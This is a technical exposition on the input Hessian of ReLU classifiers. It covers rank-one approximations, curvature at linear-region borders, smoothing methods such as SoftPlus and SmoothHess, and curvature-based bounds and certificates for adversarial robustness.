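The proof starts from vᵀHv, the variance of the logits' slopes along a unit vector v. Numbers in an interval of length R have variance at most R²/4, and the slopes of two logits along v can't differ by more than ‖w_i − w_j‖. In the two-class example, the bound is 25/4 = 6.25, which the largest eigenvalue reaches on the decision boundary. The bound holds throughout a linear region but is very loose where the network is confident. At M = 10 in that example, the largest eigenvalue is only 0.0011.

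Cheng and colleagues used Gershgorin's theorem to show that no eigenvalue of S exceeds the largest value of 2p_k(1 − p_k). For the cat, dog and fox probabilities, this limit is 0.45, and the non-zero eigenvalues of S are 0.37 and 0.12. Multiplying the limit by the square of the largest factor by which J stretches any vector gives an upper bound on the eigenvalues of H. We should first subtract the average row of J from every row, because a slope that all the logits share adds nothing to H but would inflate the bound.

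### Why one eigenvalue can dominate

Theorem 4 of Singla and colleagues assumes that the predicted class has a probability close to 1 and that the other classes share the remainder equally. The theorem states that as the number of classes grows while the remainder stays close to zero, the Hessian approaches a rank-one matrix whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the loss. An attribution method that added the Hessian to the gradient would then highlight almost the same features as the gradient alone.

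This follows from the eigenvalues of S. Suppose the predicted class has n rivals, each with a small probability ε. Any nonzero vector with a zero for the predicted class and rival entries that sum to zero is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue ε, and n − 1 of these vectors are independent. Another eigenvector, (−n, 1, ..., 1), contrasts the predicted class with all its rivals. Its eigenvalue is (n + 1)ε(1 − nε), or about (n + 1)ε when the network is confident.

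This last eigenvector is also the direction of the gradient with respect to the logits. If the predicted class is the true one, p − y = ε(−n, 1, ..., 1). Multiplying by Jᵀ gives the input gradient g, and when the leading term dominates, the Hessian is approximately

H ≈ ggᵀ / (1 − p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the predicted class. Two classes provide a check. At M = 4 in the earlier example, the approximation gives an eigenvalue of 0.45, and the exact value is 0.44.

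How dominant the leading eigenvalue is depends on the number of rivals and on how we measure dominance:

| Rivals | Eigenvalues of S, in multiples of ε | Largest one's share of the sum of squares | Largest one's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 4, 1, 1 | 89% | 67% |
| 9 | 10, then 1 eight times | 93% | 56% |
| 999 | 1,000, then 1 repeated 998 times | 99.9% | 50% |

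Singla and colleagues compare Frobenius norms in their proof, which corresponds to the column of squares. By that measure, the matrix is close to rank one for any number of equally likely rival classes. But the largest eigenvalue's share of the plain sum falls towards one half as classes are added, because the many small eigenvalues add up. If J stretches all directions equally, H has the same proportions. For a 1,000-class network, the rank-one approximation would then be good for a step along the gradient, but it would leave out about half of the curvature averaged over random directions, and so about half of the average effect of random noise. Under the same conditions, the trace is at most about twice the largest eigenvalue.

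### What the theorem assumes

The leftover probability is not usually divided equally. A classifier shown a cat, for example, usually gives "dog" a higher probability than "aeroplane". This matters little for confident predictions. If two rivals have probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, the largest eigenvalue of S accounts for 99.4% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, compared with 90% for equal rivals, and its eigenvector is about 2 degrees from p − y.

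The rank-one approximation fails when a few classes share most of the probability nearly equally. For example, if three classes each have probability one third, S has two equal nonzero eigenvalues, so no single direction dominates. Low confidence alone doesn't cause this. If one class has probability 0.5 and 999 others split the rest equally, the leading eigenvalue still accounts for 99.6% of the sum of squared eigenvalues.

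The proof also assumes that the predicted class is the true label. The label affects the gradient but not H. When a 1,000-class network is confidently wrong and gives the other classes equal probability, p − y points mainly from the true class towards the predicted one, at about 45 degrees to the leading eigenvector of S. The Hessian can still be nearly rank one, but its leading eigenvector is no longer parallel to the gradient in logit space.

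The most serious gap lies in the step from S to H. Singla and colleagues replace S with its leading term and multiply by Jᵀ and J on either side, without any condition on J. For a confident prediction, m is close to the gradient w_1 of the predicted class's logit, so

H ≈ Σ_j p_j (w_j − w_1)(w_j − w_1)ᵀ

with the sum taken over the rivals. The large eigenvalue comes from whatever these differences have in common, such as the −w_1 that appears in all of them.

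Suppose that w_1 is zero at some input, and that the gradients of 999 equally likely rivals have length one and are at right angles to each other. The differences then share no common direction, so H has 999 eigenvalues of almost the same size, and the largest accounts for about 0.1% of the sum of their squares. This example satisfies every condition stated in the theorem.

The number of classes, c, determines how unevenly J can stretch different directions before the result may fail. The leading eigenvalue of S is about c times the others, and curvature scales with the square of J's stretch, so another direction can match the leading one if J stretches it about √c times as much. That factor is about 32 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but only about 3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which makes the theorem's conclusion much more fragile for datasets with few classes.

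Singla and colleagues checked the theorem with a simulation in which the entries of J were random. They fixed the probability of the predicted class at 0.9999 and raised the number of classes from 10 to 1,000, then kept 100 classes and varied the confidence. The error of the rank-one approximation shrank quickly in both cases. They argued that random weights were sufficient because the theorem doesn't assume a trained network. But independent random gradients with many features are nearly at right angles to each other and have similar lengths, so a random J stretches all the relevant directions almost equally. The simulation therefore tests the approximation of S under favourable conditions, whereas training could make the gradients of some logits much longer than others or align them. The eigenvalues of the c-by-c matrix C would show whether a trained network's Hessian is close to rank one,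 but Singla and colleagues didn't publish them.

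## What does the pointwise Hessian miss at the borders between linear regions?

The formula H = JᵀSJ describes how the loss curves while the logit Jacobian J stays fixed. When the input crosses a border into another linear region, a ReLU unit switches on or off and J changes abruptly. The pointwise Hessian inside a region does not include that change, however close the border is.

### How the gradient jumps

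Let a be the weighted sum that enters the switching unit. The border is the surface where a = 0, and the gradient of a, written n, is perpendicular to it. Let u be the list of slopes of the c logits with respect to the unit's output. The unit adds nothing to J while it is off, and a rank-one matrix once it is on:

J_on = J_off + u nᵀ

A step along the border is perpendicular to n, so the extra matrix maps it to zero. This must hold because the logits are continuous, so the linear functions on the two sides agree everywhere on the border.

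The probabilities are continuous too, so the gradient of the loss, Jᵀ(p − y), jumps by s n, where s = uᵀ(p − y) is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Where a slope jumps, the second derivative is a spike with zero width and an area equal to the jump. In the full input Hessian, the spike is the matrix s nnᵀ/‖n‖, concentrated on the border. It bends the loss upwards if s is positive and downwards if s is negative.

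The spikes at the borders depend on the true label, unlike the Hessian of the loss inside a region. In the small one-input network from the first section, the second unit switches on at x = 1, where class A has probability 0.73. The slope of the loss jumps there from −0.54 to 0.54 if A is the true class, and from 1.46 to −1.46 if B is.

Automatic differentiation treats the slope of a ReLU as 0 or 1 and its second derivative as 0, so the Hessian it computes leaves out every spike. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) proves that the Hessian of a smooth loss on a ReLU network is continuous inside each region but can be discontinuous at a border, and gives two examples with the output y = ReLU(x). With the loss ½(y − 1)², the loss's slope jumps from 0 to −1 at x = 0. With ½y², only the second derivative jumps, from 0 to 1. The slope is continuous, so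 s = 0 and there is no spike.

The spikes have a definite total, even though the Hessian has no ordinary value on a border. The change in gradient between two inputs is the integral of the Hessian, spikes included, along the path between them, and *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to bound the change. In a piecewise linear function, such as a logit, the spikes are the only curvature. *Delaunay-Triangulation-Based Learning with Hessian Total-Variation Regularization* (2022) defines the Hessian of such functions through weak derivatives, which extend differentiation to functions with kinks. *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (2021) proves that the total size of this Hessian is the sum, over all borders, of the length of the gradient jump times the border's area.

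### Why the loss can be non-convex

The loss can be non-convex despite its positive semidefinite Hessian, so it can rise above the straight line between two points on its graph. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of two step functions, which has zero second derivative away from the steps but isn't convex. A ReLU network's output is continuous, but downward jumps in slope at the borders have the same effect.

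The small network shows this when B is the true class. Its loss is 0.69 at x = 0.5, 1.31 at x = 1 and 0.69 again at x = 1.5. The loss peaks at x = 1, although its second derivative is 0.79 just to the left and right of that point. Since the loss is convex inside each region, isolated peaks can occur only on borders, where the pointwise Hessian doesn't exist.

### A border between the input and the decision boundary

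The practical danger is a border that lies between an input and the decision boundary. Take a two-class network with one input, whose margin for the true class is

M(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 0.1, the margin is 1.9 and falls with slope −1. The true class has probability 0.87, so the second derivative of the loss is 0.87 × 0.13 × 1² = 0.11. If the margin kept falling at this rate, the decision boundary would be 1.9 away. But a second unit switches on at x = 0.5 and changes the slope to −4, so the margin reaches zero at x = 0.875. The true distance is 0.775, less than half the estimate.

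The pointwise second derivative doesn't improve the estimate. A quadratic model of the loss, built from its value, slope and second derivative at x = 0.1, reaches log 2, the loss when the two classes tie, at a distance of 2.18.

Over a step of length 1, from x = 0.1 to x = 1.1, the slope of the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.84. The average second derivative is therefore about 2.7, roughly 24 times the pointwise value. The spike at x = 0.5 accounts for only 0.55 of this rise, while 2.11 comes from the region beyond the border. The margin there is four times as steep, so the squared-slope factor in the Hessian is 16 times as large. A quadratic model that uses 2.7 instead of 0.11 puts the boundary 0.59 away, which is too short but much more accurate than the estimate from the pointwise value.

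### Measuring the gradient over a finite step

The calculation just made is the simplest repair. It replaces the Hessian-vector product Hz, for a direction z of length one, with a difference between two gradients:

Hz ≈ [g(x + hz) − g(x)] / h

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this formula to compare the curvature of networks before and after adversarial training. They chose a finite step h because an attack moves the input by a finite amount and a vanishing step might capture only very local variation. A finite step also includes the effect of surrounding linear regions. *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (2019) defines a finite-step Hessian of the network's output in the same way, but sets it to zero for directions that leave the surface the data lie on.

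A finite difference averages the second derivative along the step. A spike of area w contributes w/h if the step crosses it and nothing if it doesn't, so the result can change sharply with h. In the border example, a step of 0.39 ends just before the border at x = 0.5 and gives 0.13, while a step of 0.41 crosses it and gives 1.52. If h is very large, the result falls towards zero, because the loss approaches a straight line once the network gives a wrong class nearly all the probability. If h is very small, the result is the pointwise value again but with more rounding error, because the computer subtracts two nearly equal gradients and divides by a tiny number.

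When a finite-difference step crosses a border, the estimate of Hz no longer behaves like a matrix multiplied by z. Reversing z should reverse Hz, but in the example a forward step of length 1 gives 2.71 and a backward step gives −0.13, because the loss is flat for x below zero. Power iteration and the Lanczos algorithm assume a fixed symmetric matrix, so the eigenvalues they produce from finite differences summarize curvature at scale h and are not the exact eigenvalues of any Hessian.

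Anyone who reuses a published value of h also has to know which pixel scale it belongs to. In their training experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set h to 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Their direction z has length one and changes every input feature by the same amount. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of 1.5 changes each CIFAR-10 feature by about 0.03 brightness levels, while the attacks in the same experiment could change it by 8. If the features were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the same h would change each one by the equivalent of 6.9 levels.

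### Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus

A different repair rounds off the kinks. The SoftPlus function

softplus(t) = log(1 + exp(βt)) / β

is close to ReLU when t is far from zero, and its largest error is log(2)/β, at t = 0. Its second derivative is a bump that peaks at β/4 when t = 0, which agrees with the bound on the change of its slope in *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (2025). The bump is about 3.5/β wide at half its height and always has area 1, the size of the jump in a ReLU's slope. Raising β thus makes the bump taller and narrower, until it turns back into a spike that only an input exactly on the border would register.

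In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) make this replacement after training, without changing the weights, so that their method for scoring feature interactions works on ReLU networks. They rely on an earlier proof that, for large enough β, the swap barely changes a trained network's outputs and gradients. Their method integrates second derivatives numerically, and they prove that for a network with a single unit, an error of ε requires at most order dβ²/ε points. A smaller β therefore reduces the computation as well as smoothing the network.

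In the border example, smoothing both ReLUs raises the second derivative of the loss at x = 0.1 from 0.11 to 0.37 for β = 20 and to 0.54 for β = 5. At β = 20, almost all of the increase comes from the nearby border at x = 0, which lies in the opposite direction from the decision boundary. At β = 1, the smoothed network misclassifies x = 0.1, so its curvature is that of a classifier that behaves differently from the original.

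Another weakness of SoftPlus is that its Hessian can depend on how the weights are scaled, because β sets the width of the smoothing in terms of each unit's incoming sum rather than distance in the input. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change a ReLU network's output or input Hessian, but it makes a SoftPlus unit behave as if its β were ten times larger. In the border example at β = 10, rescaling the first unit this way lowers the measured second derivative from 0.41 to 0.20.

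Other smooth substitutes for ReLU also need checking. *H-Sets* (2026), a method that finds groups of interacting image features, replaces SoftPlus with a formula based on √(t² + 0.001) because the explanations were less noisy. As printed, the formula's slope rises to 1 just below zero, drops to 0 at zero, and rises to 1 again. The drop leaves a kink at zero, and automatic differentiation misses the negative spike in curvature there. The remaining positive curvature adds up to 2 instead of 1.

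### Smoothing the whole network with Gaussian noise

Smoothing the network's output instead of each unit inside it avoids the dependence on weight scaling. Let f be a logit, a probability, the loss or the output of a hidden unit, and let δ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input feature. The average of f(x + δ) over the noise is the convolution of f with a Gaussian, so it is a smooth function of x even if f has kinks.

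The obvious way to get the Hessian of this average fails. Averaging the pointwise Hessian over many noisy inputs gives exactly zero for a logit, since a random input almost never lands on a border. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, use gradients instead:

Hessian of the smoothed f = E[g(x + δ) δᵀ] / σ²

where g is the gradient of f and E is the average over the noise. The formula is a form of Stein's lemma, a result about averages over Gaussian variables. The usual version equates the right-hand side with the average Hessian of f and requires a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks don't have. Torop and colleagues prove that the right-hand side still equals the Hessian of the smoothed function whenever the slopes of f are bounded. The proof moves both derivatives from f onto the Gaussian density, which is smooth.

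The right-hand side is also the slope of the best straight-line fit of the gradient against the displacement δ. The smoothed Hessian is therefore zero if the gradient is the same at every noisy input, and nonzero if the noise reaches across a border where the gradient jumps. For a single ReLU, the smoothed second derivative is the Gaussian density, which peaks at about 0.4/σ at the kink.

The estimate takes three steps:

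1. Draw n noise vectors δ and compute the gradient at each x + δ with one backward pass.
2. Multiply each gradient by the transpose of its δ, average the n matrices and divide by σ².
3. Average the result with its own transpose. The true Hessian is symmetric, but an average over finitely many draws usually isn't.

Averaging the same gradients without multiplying by δ gives SmoothGrad, an older method for reducing noise in attributions. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the same smoothed function, so the two methods together give a quadratic model of f around x.

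Torop and colleagues found that using −δ alongside every δ can make the estimate converge faster. Each pair contributes δ times the difference between the gradients at x + δ and x − δ, so a constant gradient cancels exactly instead of only on average. SmoothHess then amounts to an average of finite differences over random steps.

Their guarantee covers functions that are linear on finitely many pieces. The largest error in any direction is at most ε with probability at least 1 − γ, for ε and γ up to 1, if

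n ≥ (4/ε²) (C√d + √(log(4/γ)/k))²

The theorem has one pair of constants, C and k, for the positive part of the matrix and another pair for the negative part, and the larger of the two resulting requirements applies. The required number of draws therefore grows in proportion to the number of input features and to 1/ε². The theorem doesn't specify how the constants depend on the network and on σ, so a user can't calculate from it how many draws to take. In a single draw, an entry of the matrix has a standard deviation of roughly the slope of f divided by σ, so halving σ requires about four times as many draws for the same absolute error.

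The size of the d-by-d matrix is a separate obstacle for large images. Torop and colleagues suggest a version of power iteration that would find only the matrix's leading eigenvectors.

### How well SmoothHess describes real networks

Torop and colleagues tested the method on fully connected ReLU networks for MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images, and on an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. Their first test measured how well a quadratic model predicts the network's output at random points within a given distance of an image. For each dataset, they tested the logit of the predicted class and one hidden unit at distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

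SmoothHess combined with SmoothGrad had the lowest average squared error in all 18 combinations, although only three values of its σ were tested, compared with more than a hundred values of β for SoftPlus. Its error was 9% to 93% lower than that of a SoftPlus network's gradient and Hessian, with the largest improvements on CIFAR-10. The second test attacked the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The middle columns show the error for the logit, and the last column shows the share of images that kept their predicted class after an attack of length 0.4.

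| Model of the network | Error within 0.25 | Error within 1 | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 5.0 | 34.0% |
| SoftPlus gradient | 0.013 | 0.52 | 29.5% |
| SoftPlus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.25 | 23.5% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.49 | 17.0% |
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.12 | 15.0% |

The smoothed Hessian clearly improves the description of the logit, cutting SmoothGrad's error by a factor of 13 at the smaller distance and 4 at the larger one. The advantage over SoftPlus is less certain at some distances. Within 0.5, the average error is 0.022 for SmoothHess and 0.033 for SoftPlus, but the errors vary so much across the 100 test images that each average has a standard error of more than 0.01. With a 101-layer network on the same dataset, SmoothHess again had the lowest error at all three distances.

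The smoothed Hessian helped much less in the attacks. Most of the improvement over the plain gradient came from averaging the gradient with SmoothGrad. Adding SmoothHess lowered the share from 17% to 15%, or 4 of the 200 test images, and at length 1 the attack with SmoothGrad alone was stronger. The pointwise Hessian of the probability, which isn't zero, helped even less, lowering the share from 34.0% to 32.5% when added to the plain gradient.

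Two artificial datasets show the difference between smoothing a network's activations, as SoftPlus does, and smoothing its output, as SmoothHess does. In the first, the target is K times the product of two features, and K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. The mixed second derivative around the origin should therefore average 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for every σ² above roughly 0.003, because Gaussian noise treats all directions alike. The SoftPlus Hessian came near 2.5 only for a narrow range of β. In the second dataset, the mixed derivative is 1 within a distance of 1.2 from the origin and −5 beyond it. As σ grew, the SmoothHess value fell from near 1 towards −5, while the SoftPlus values showed no such pattern. The second dataset's targets are an imperfect standard because they have sudden jumps that a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly.

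### How the answer depends on the scale

Each of the three repairs has a setting that controls how much of the area around the point it includes. The table shows their results for the loss in the border example at x = 0.1, where the pointwise second derivative is 0.11. The settings run from fine to coarse, and the last method smooths the loss directly.

| Step h | Finite difference | β | SoftPlus | σ | Gaussian smoothing |
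|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 20 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 2 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.13 |

At their finest settings, SoftPlus and Gaussian smoothing give the pointwise value, and the finite difference comes close to it. At coarser settings the three methods give different values, partly because the finite difference steps only towards the decision boundary, whereas Gaussian noise gives equal weight to the flat region on the other side. A finite-scale curvature value therefore means little without its method and setting, and results from different methods aren't directly comparable.

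For Gaussian smoothing, one can start with σ = r/√d. When the dimension d is large, almost all noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, so this choice samples the network at a distance of about r from the input. For CIFAR-10 and r = 1, it gives σ = 0.018. In the first test, Torop and colleagues tried this value, three quarters of it, and half of it. According to the reported settings, three quarters worked best in all 18 combinations.

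No comparable rule exists for β. In the same test, the best β for the logit on MNIST was 400, 200 and 95 at the three distances, roughly halving each time the distance doubled. But on CIFAR-10 at distance 0.25, the best β was 11.5 for the 18-layer network and 41 for the 101-layer one. A β that suits one network may be badly wrong for another, as we would expect, since β is tied to the sums inside the units.

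The best σ also depends on the purpose. For attacks, the values that worked best with SmoothHess correspond to noise 1.5 to 11 times as long as the attack. Torop and colleagues dropped the geometric rule for this test, reasoning that an attack depends on the most extreme behaviour nearby, not the average.

More recent papers haven't produced a general way to choose the smoothing scale. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) smooths ReLU networks with SoftPlus and proposes SmoothHess as a possible replacement. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats β as the precision of an approximate Gaussian convolution, which links the two kinds of smoothing for a single unit but not for a deep network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls Gaussian smoothing the standard remedy for ReLU networks and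 uses it to extend its stability theory to them. The smoothed function approaches the original as σ goes to zero, but the limit on how fast its gradient changes depends on σ, and the paper uses that limit in its analysis without computing it. For robustness, it is sensible to match the scale to the size of the input change being studied and to repeat the measurement at several nearby scales. If the result changes greatly between them, a single curvature value describes the network poorly around that input.

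## What can curvature prove about the distance to a wrong answer?

Finding the exact distance from an input to the nearest wrong answer is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers usually look for lower bounds. The gradient shows how fast the network's output changes at the input, and a limit on how much the gradient can change nearby also limits how close an input with a different predicted class can be. The curvature at the input alone gives only an estimate of this distance, because a proof needs a limit that holds at every point the perturbed input could reach.

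### Bounds from a quadratic model of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider a classifier with two classes and replace the loss around an input x with a quadratic function of the step r:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½rᵀHr

Here g is the gradient of the loss and H its input Hessian. With two classes, the prediction becomes wrong when the loss reaches log 2, or about 0.693, because the true class then has probability one half. Let Δ be the gap between log 2 and the current loss. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of H, v its eigenvector of length one, and s = |gᵀv| the steepness of the loss along v. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the length of r*, the shortest step for which the quadratic model reaches log 2:

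(√(‖g‖² + 2λΔ) − ‖g‖) / λ ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (√(s² + 2λΔ) − s) / λ

For the lower bound, suppose r* has length α. The slope term gᵀr* is at most ‖g‖α, and the curvature term is at most ½λα². Together they must raise the loss by at least Δ, so

‖g‖α + ½λα² ≥ Δ

Solving this inequality for α gives the lower bound. A step of length α along v, or along −v if the loss falls in the direction of v, raises the model's loss by sα + ½λα². Setting this equal to Δ and solving for α gives the upper bound, since r* is the shortest step that raises the model's loss by Δ.

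The two bounds are equal when g is parallel to v, because s then equals ‖g‖ and the slope and curvature are greatest in the same direction. If g and Δ stay fixed, both bounds shrink as λ grows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take this as theoretical evidence that low curvature favours robustness.

### Testing the bounds on a two-class network

In the earlier two-class example, the logit gradients differ by a = (3, 4), which has length 5. At margin 2 the loss is 0.127, so Δ = 0.566. The loss gradient g has length 0.596, and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is λ = 2.62, with eigenvector v. Both g and v lie along a, so the bounds coincide at 0.468.

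The true distance is 2/5 = 0.4, provided that the linear region extends that far, because the margin falls by at most 5 per unit of distance. The "lower bound" of 0.468 would therefore be false for the network, although its proof is sound for the quadratic model.

The model fails because the loss rises faster than its quadratic approximation. On the way to the decision boundary, the second derivative of the loss grows from 2.62 to 6.25, while the model keeps it at 2.62. At a distance of 0.4, the model's loss is only 0.575 instead of 0.693. The same thing happens in any two-class network whose margin is linear up to the boundary, since p(1 − p) grows as p falls towards one half. The error increases with the network's confidence:

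| Margin | True distance | Estimate from the loss gradient alone, Δ/‖g‖ | Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.283 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.950 | 0.468 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 7.51 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 2 | 3,053 | 34.7 |

The second derivative gives a much better estimate of the distance than the gradient of the loss does, but at margin 10 the estimate is still 17 times too long. Dividing the margin by the length of its own gradient would give the exact distance in every row.

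The advice to lower the curvature also depends on g and Δ staying fixed, but in a softmax classifier they change along with the curvature. If we double all the logits, no predicted class changes, and for a point with margin 2 the decision boundary stays 0.4 away. Yet the curvature there falls from 2.62 to 1.77, and the estimate from Theorem 1 rises from 0.468 to 0.778.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, Δ/‖g‖ − 2λΔ²/‖g‖³, and a simpler upper bound, Δ/s. At margin 2 the simpler lower bound is about −7, which is uninformative because a distance can't be negative. In the two-class example, this bound is positive only if the probability of the predicted class is below about 0.65.

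In real networks, g and v need not be parallel. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, s/‖g‖ averaged 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. If s/‖g‖ were 0.43 in the example, with the other numbers unchanged, the upper bound would rise from 0.468 to 0.566. The distance between the two bounds can thus be smaller than the error of the quadratic model.

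With three or more classes, a loss of log 2 no longer marks the decision boundary. If the true class has probability 0.4 and two rivals have 0.3 each, the loss is 0.92, above log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the prediction is correct. A wrong prediction still requires a loss of at least log 2, so the extra classes affect only the upper bound. Borders between linear regions can distort both bounds, as in the previous section's example.

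The lower bound becomes a guarantee if we replace λ with a number K that the curvature doesn't exceed anywhere within the distance in question. The true loss then can't rise faster than the quadratic in the proof. In the two-class example, the curvature never exceeds 6.25, and K = 6.25 gives a bound of 0.341, which is below 0.4. But this works only within one linear region, because no finite K is large enough at a border where the slope of the loss jumps upwards.

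### Bounding the curvature throughout a ball

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for the margin instead of the loss, which removes the distortion from the softmax. For two classes, let M(x) be the margin at a correctly classified input. Let K_R be the largest absolute eigenvalue that the Hessian of M has anywhere within distance R of x. Then

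distance to a wrong answer ≥ max over R > 0 of min{ R, M(x) / (‖∇M(x)‖ + ½R·K_R) }

The proof writes the margin after a step δ as its value at x, plus a slope term, plus an integral of the second derivative along the step. If δ is no longer than R, the margin can fall by at most

‖∇M(x)‖·‖δ‖ + ½K_R‖δ‖² ≤ ‖δ‖(‖∇M(x)‖ + ½R·K_R)

A step that changes the prediction must lower the margin by at least M(x), so dividing M(x) by the bracket gives a lower bound on ‖δ‖. The argument covers only steps of length at most R, so the theorem takes the smaller of this bound and R. Any R gives a valid result, so we can choose the one that gives the largest bound. With more than two classes, we apply the theorem to the margin over each rival class separately and take the smallest bound. The full version also covers other norms, including ℓ∞.

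If K_R has the same value K for every R, the best choice of R turns the bound into

(√(‖∇M‖² + 2K·M) − ‖∇M‖) / K

This is the lower bound of Theorem 1, with the margin in place of the loss gap and a limit on curvature in place of the curvature at x.

The theorem assumes that the logits are twice continuously differentiable, and it would be false without that assumption. For a ReLU network, a program that computes K_R by automatic differentiation would return zero, and the bound would then be M(x)/‖∇M(x)‖, the distance at which the margin would reach zero if its slope never changed. In the border example that distance is 1.9, more than twice the true distance of 0.775.

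A 2017 theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko, which Mustafa and colleagues extend, avoids this weakness by dividing the margin by its steepest gradient in the ball instead of estimating how far the gradient can change. In the border example, the margin is 1.9 and its steepest slope is 4, which gives 0.475, a valid lower bound on the distance. The theorem formally assumes continuous gradients, but the same argument works for ReLU networks as long as the search for the steepest gradient covers every linear region in the ball.

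Smoothing the ReLUs makes the curvature bound valid again, but only for the smoothed network. If we replace both ReLUs in the border example with SoftPlus, the true distance stays at about 0.775 for β of 20 or more. The theorem's lower bound falls from 0.447 at β = 20 to 0.352 at β = 100 and 0.119 at β = 1,000. As β grows, the smoothed network gets closer to the original and the bound approaches 0.1, the distance from the input to the nearest border between linear regions.

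Mustafa and colleagues used smooth networks in their experiments, replacing the ReLUs with Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, and max pooling with convolutions that skip positions. K_R required too much computation to use during training, so they penalized the size of the Hessian at x itself, assuming that the margin is roughly quadratic nearby. This is a reasonable training penalty, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum distance to a wrong answer.

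### Certificates for networks with smooth activations

A robustness certificate is a distance within which the predicted class provably cannot change. To get one from curvature, we need a proven, computable bound on the Hessian of the margin.

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, supply such a limit and a method for using it. Let M be the margin over one rival class. The nearest point on the decision boundary minimises ½‖x′ − x‖² among all points x′ where M(x′) = 0. Instead of enforcing this condition, the method adds it to the objective with a weight η:

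½‖x′ − x‖² + ηM(x′)

The second term vanishes on the decision boundary, so the minimum of this expression over all x′ is at most half the squared distance to the boundary. The expression's Hessian is the identity matrix plus η times the Hessian of M. If no eigenvalue of M's Hessian is below −K anywhere, the expression is convex for every η between 0 and 1/K, even though M isn't, and gradient steps find its true minimum. The method then searches for the η that gives the largest lower bound on the distance.

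If the minimising point lies on the decision boundary, it is the nearest boundary point and the certificate is exact. Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks with a penalty on K and could verify this for 44% of MNIST test images with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

The certificate depends heavily on how close K is to the true curvature. In a network with one hidden layer, the Hessian of M is a sum of fixed matrices, each weighted by the second derivative of the activation function at one unit. The sigmoid's second derivative lies between −0.096 and 0.096, so a single limit on the curvature holds for every input. For deeper networks, the method multiplies limits for successive layers, so their errors multiply too. The table shows MNIST results for sigmoid networks that Singla and Feizi trained on adversarial inputs,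 with and without a small penalty on K. The curvature columns are averages over pairs of true and rival classes.

| Layers | Penalty | Largest curvature found at test images | Proven limit K | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 7.2 | 72 | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 2 | yes | 2.8 | 5.5 | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| 3 | no | 19.2 | 3,295 | 90.3% | 0% |
| 3 | yes | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
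| 4 | no | 87 | 343,582 | 83.0% | 0% |
| 4 | yes | 1.7 | 10.2 | 94.7% | 93.4% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate exceeds a chosen distance, here 0.5. The four-layer network without the penalty withstood an attack on 83% of the images, but the method couldn't certify any of them. A certificate of nearly zero therefore doesn't mean the network is fragile.

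At the larger distance of 1.58, certified accuracy on MNIST was 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% for SoftPlus networks with two, three and four layers. The best competing methods in the comparison, which track the range of values each unit can take, reached about 45% at each depth. On CIFAR-10, a two-layer network reached 26.5% certified accuracy at distance 0.5, but classified only 45.4% of unaltered images correctly.

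Unless they specify otherwise, Singla and Feizi compute the certificate only against the class with the second-highest logit. The boundary with another class can be closer to the input if the margin over that class falls more steeply. Certified accuracy against all other classes may therefore be lower than the published figures.

A single K for all inputs is also loose for most of them, because it must cover the most curved ones. Mustafa and colleagues measured the Hessian of the margin at MNIST test images and found a distribution with a long tail. Singla and Feizi tried limits that hold only near the input. For a normally trained two-layer network, this raised the average certificate from 0.50 to 0.58, but it added little after training with the penalty. Extending this directly to deeper networks brought no significant improvement.

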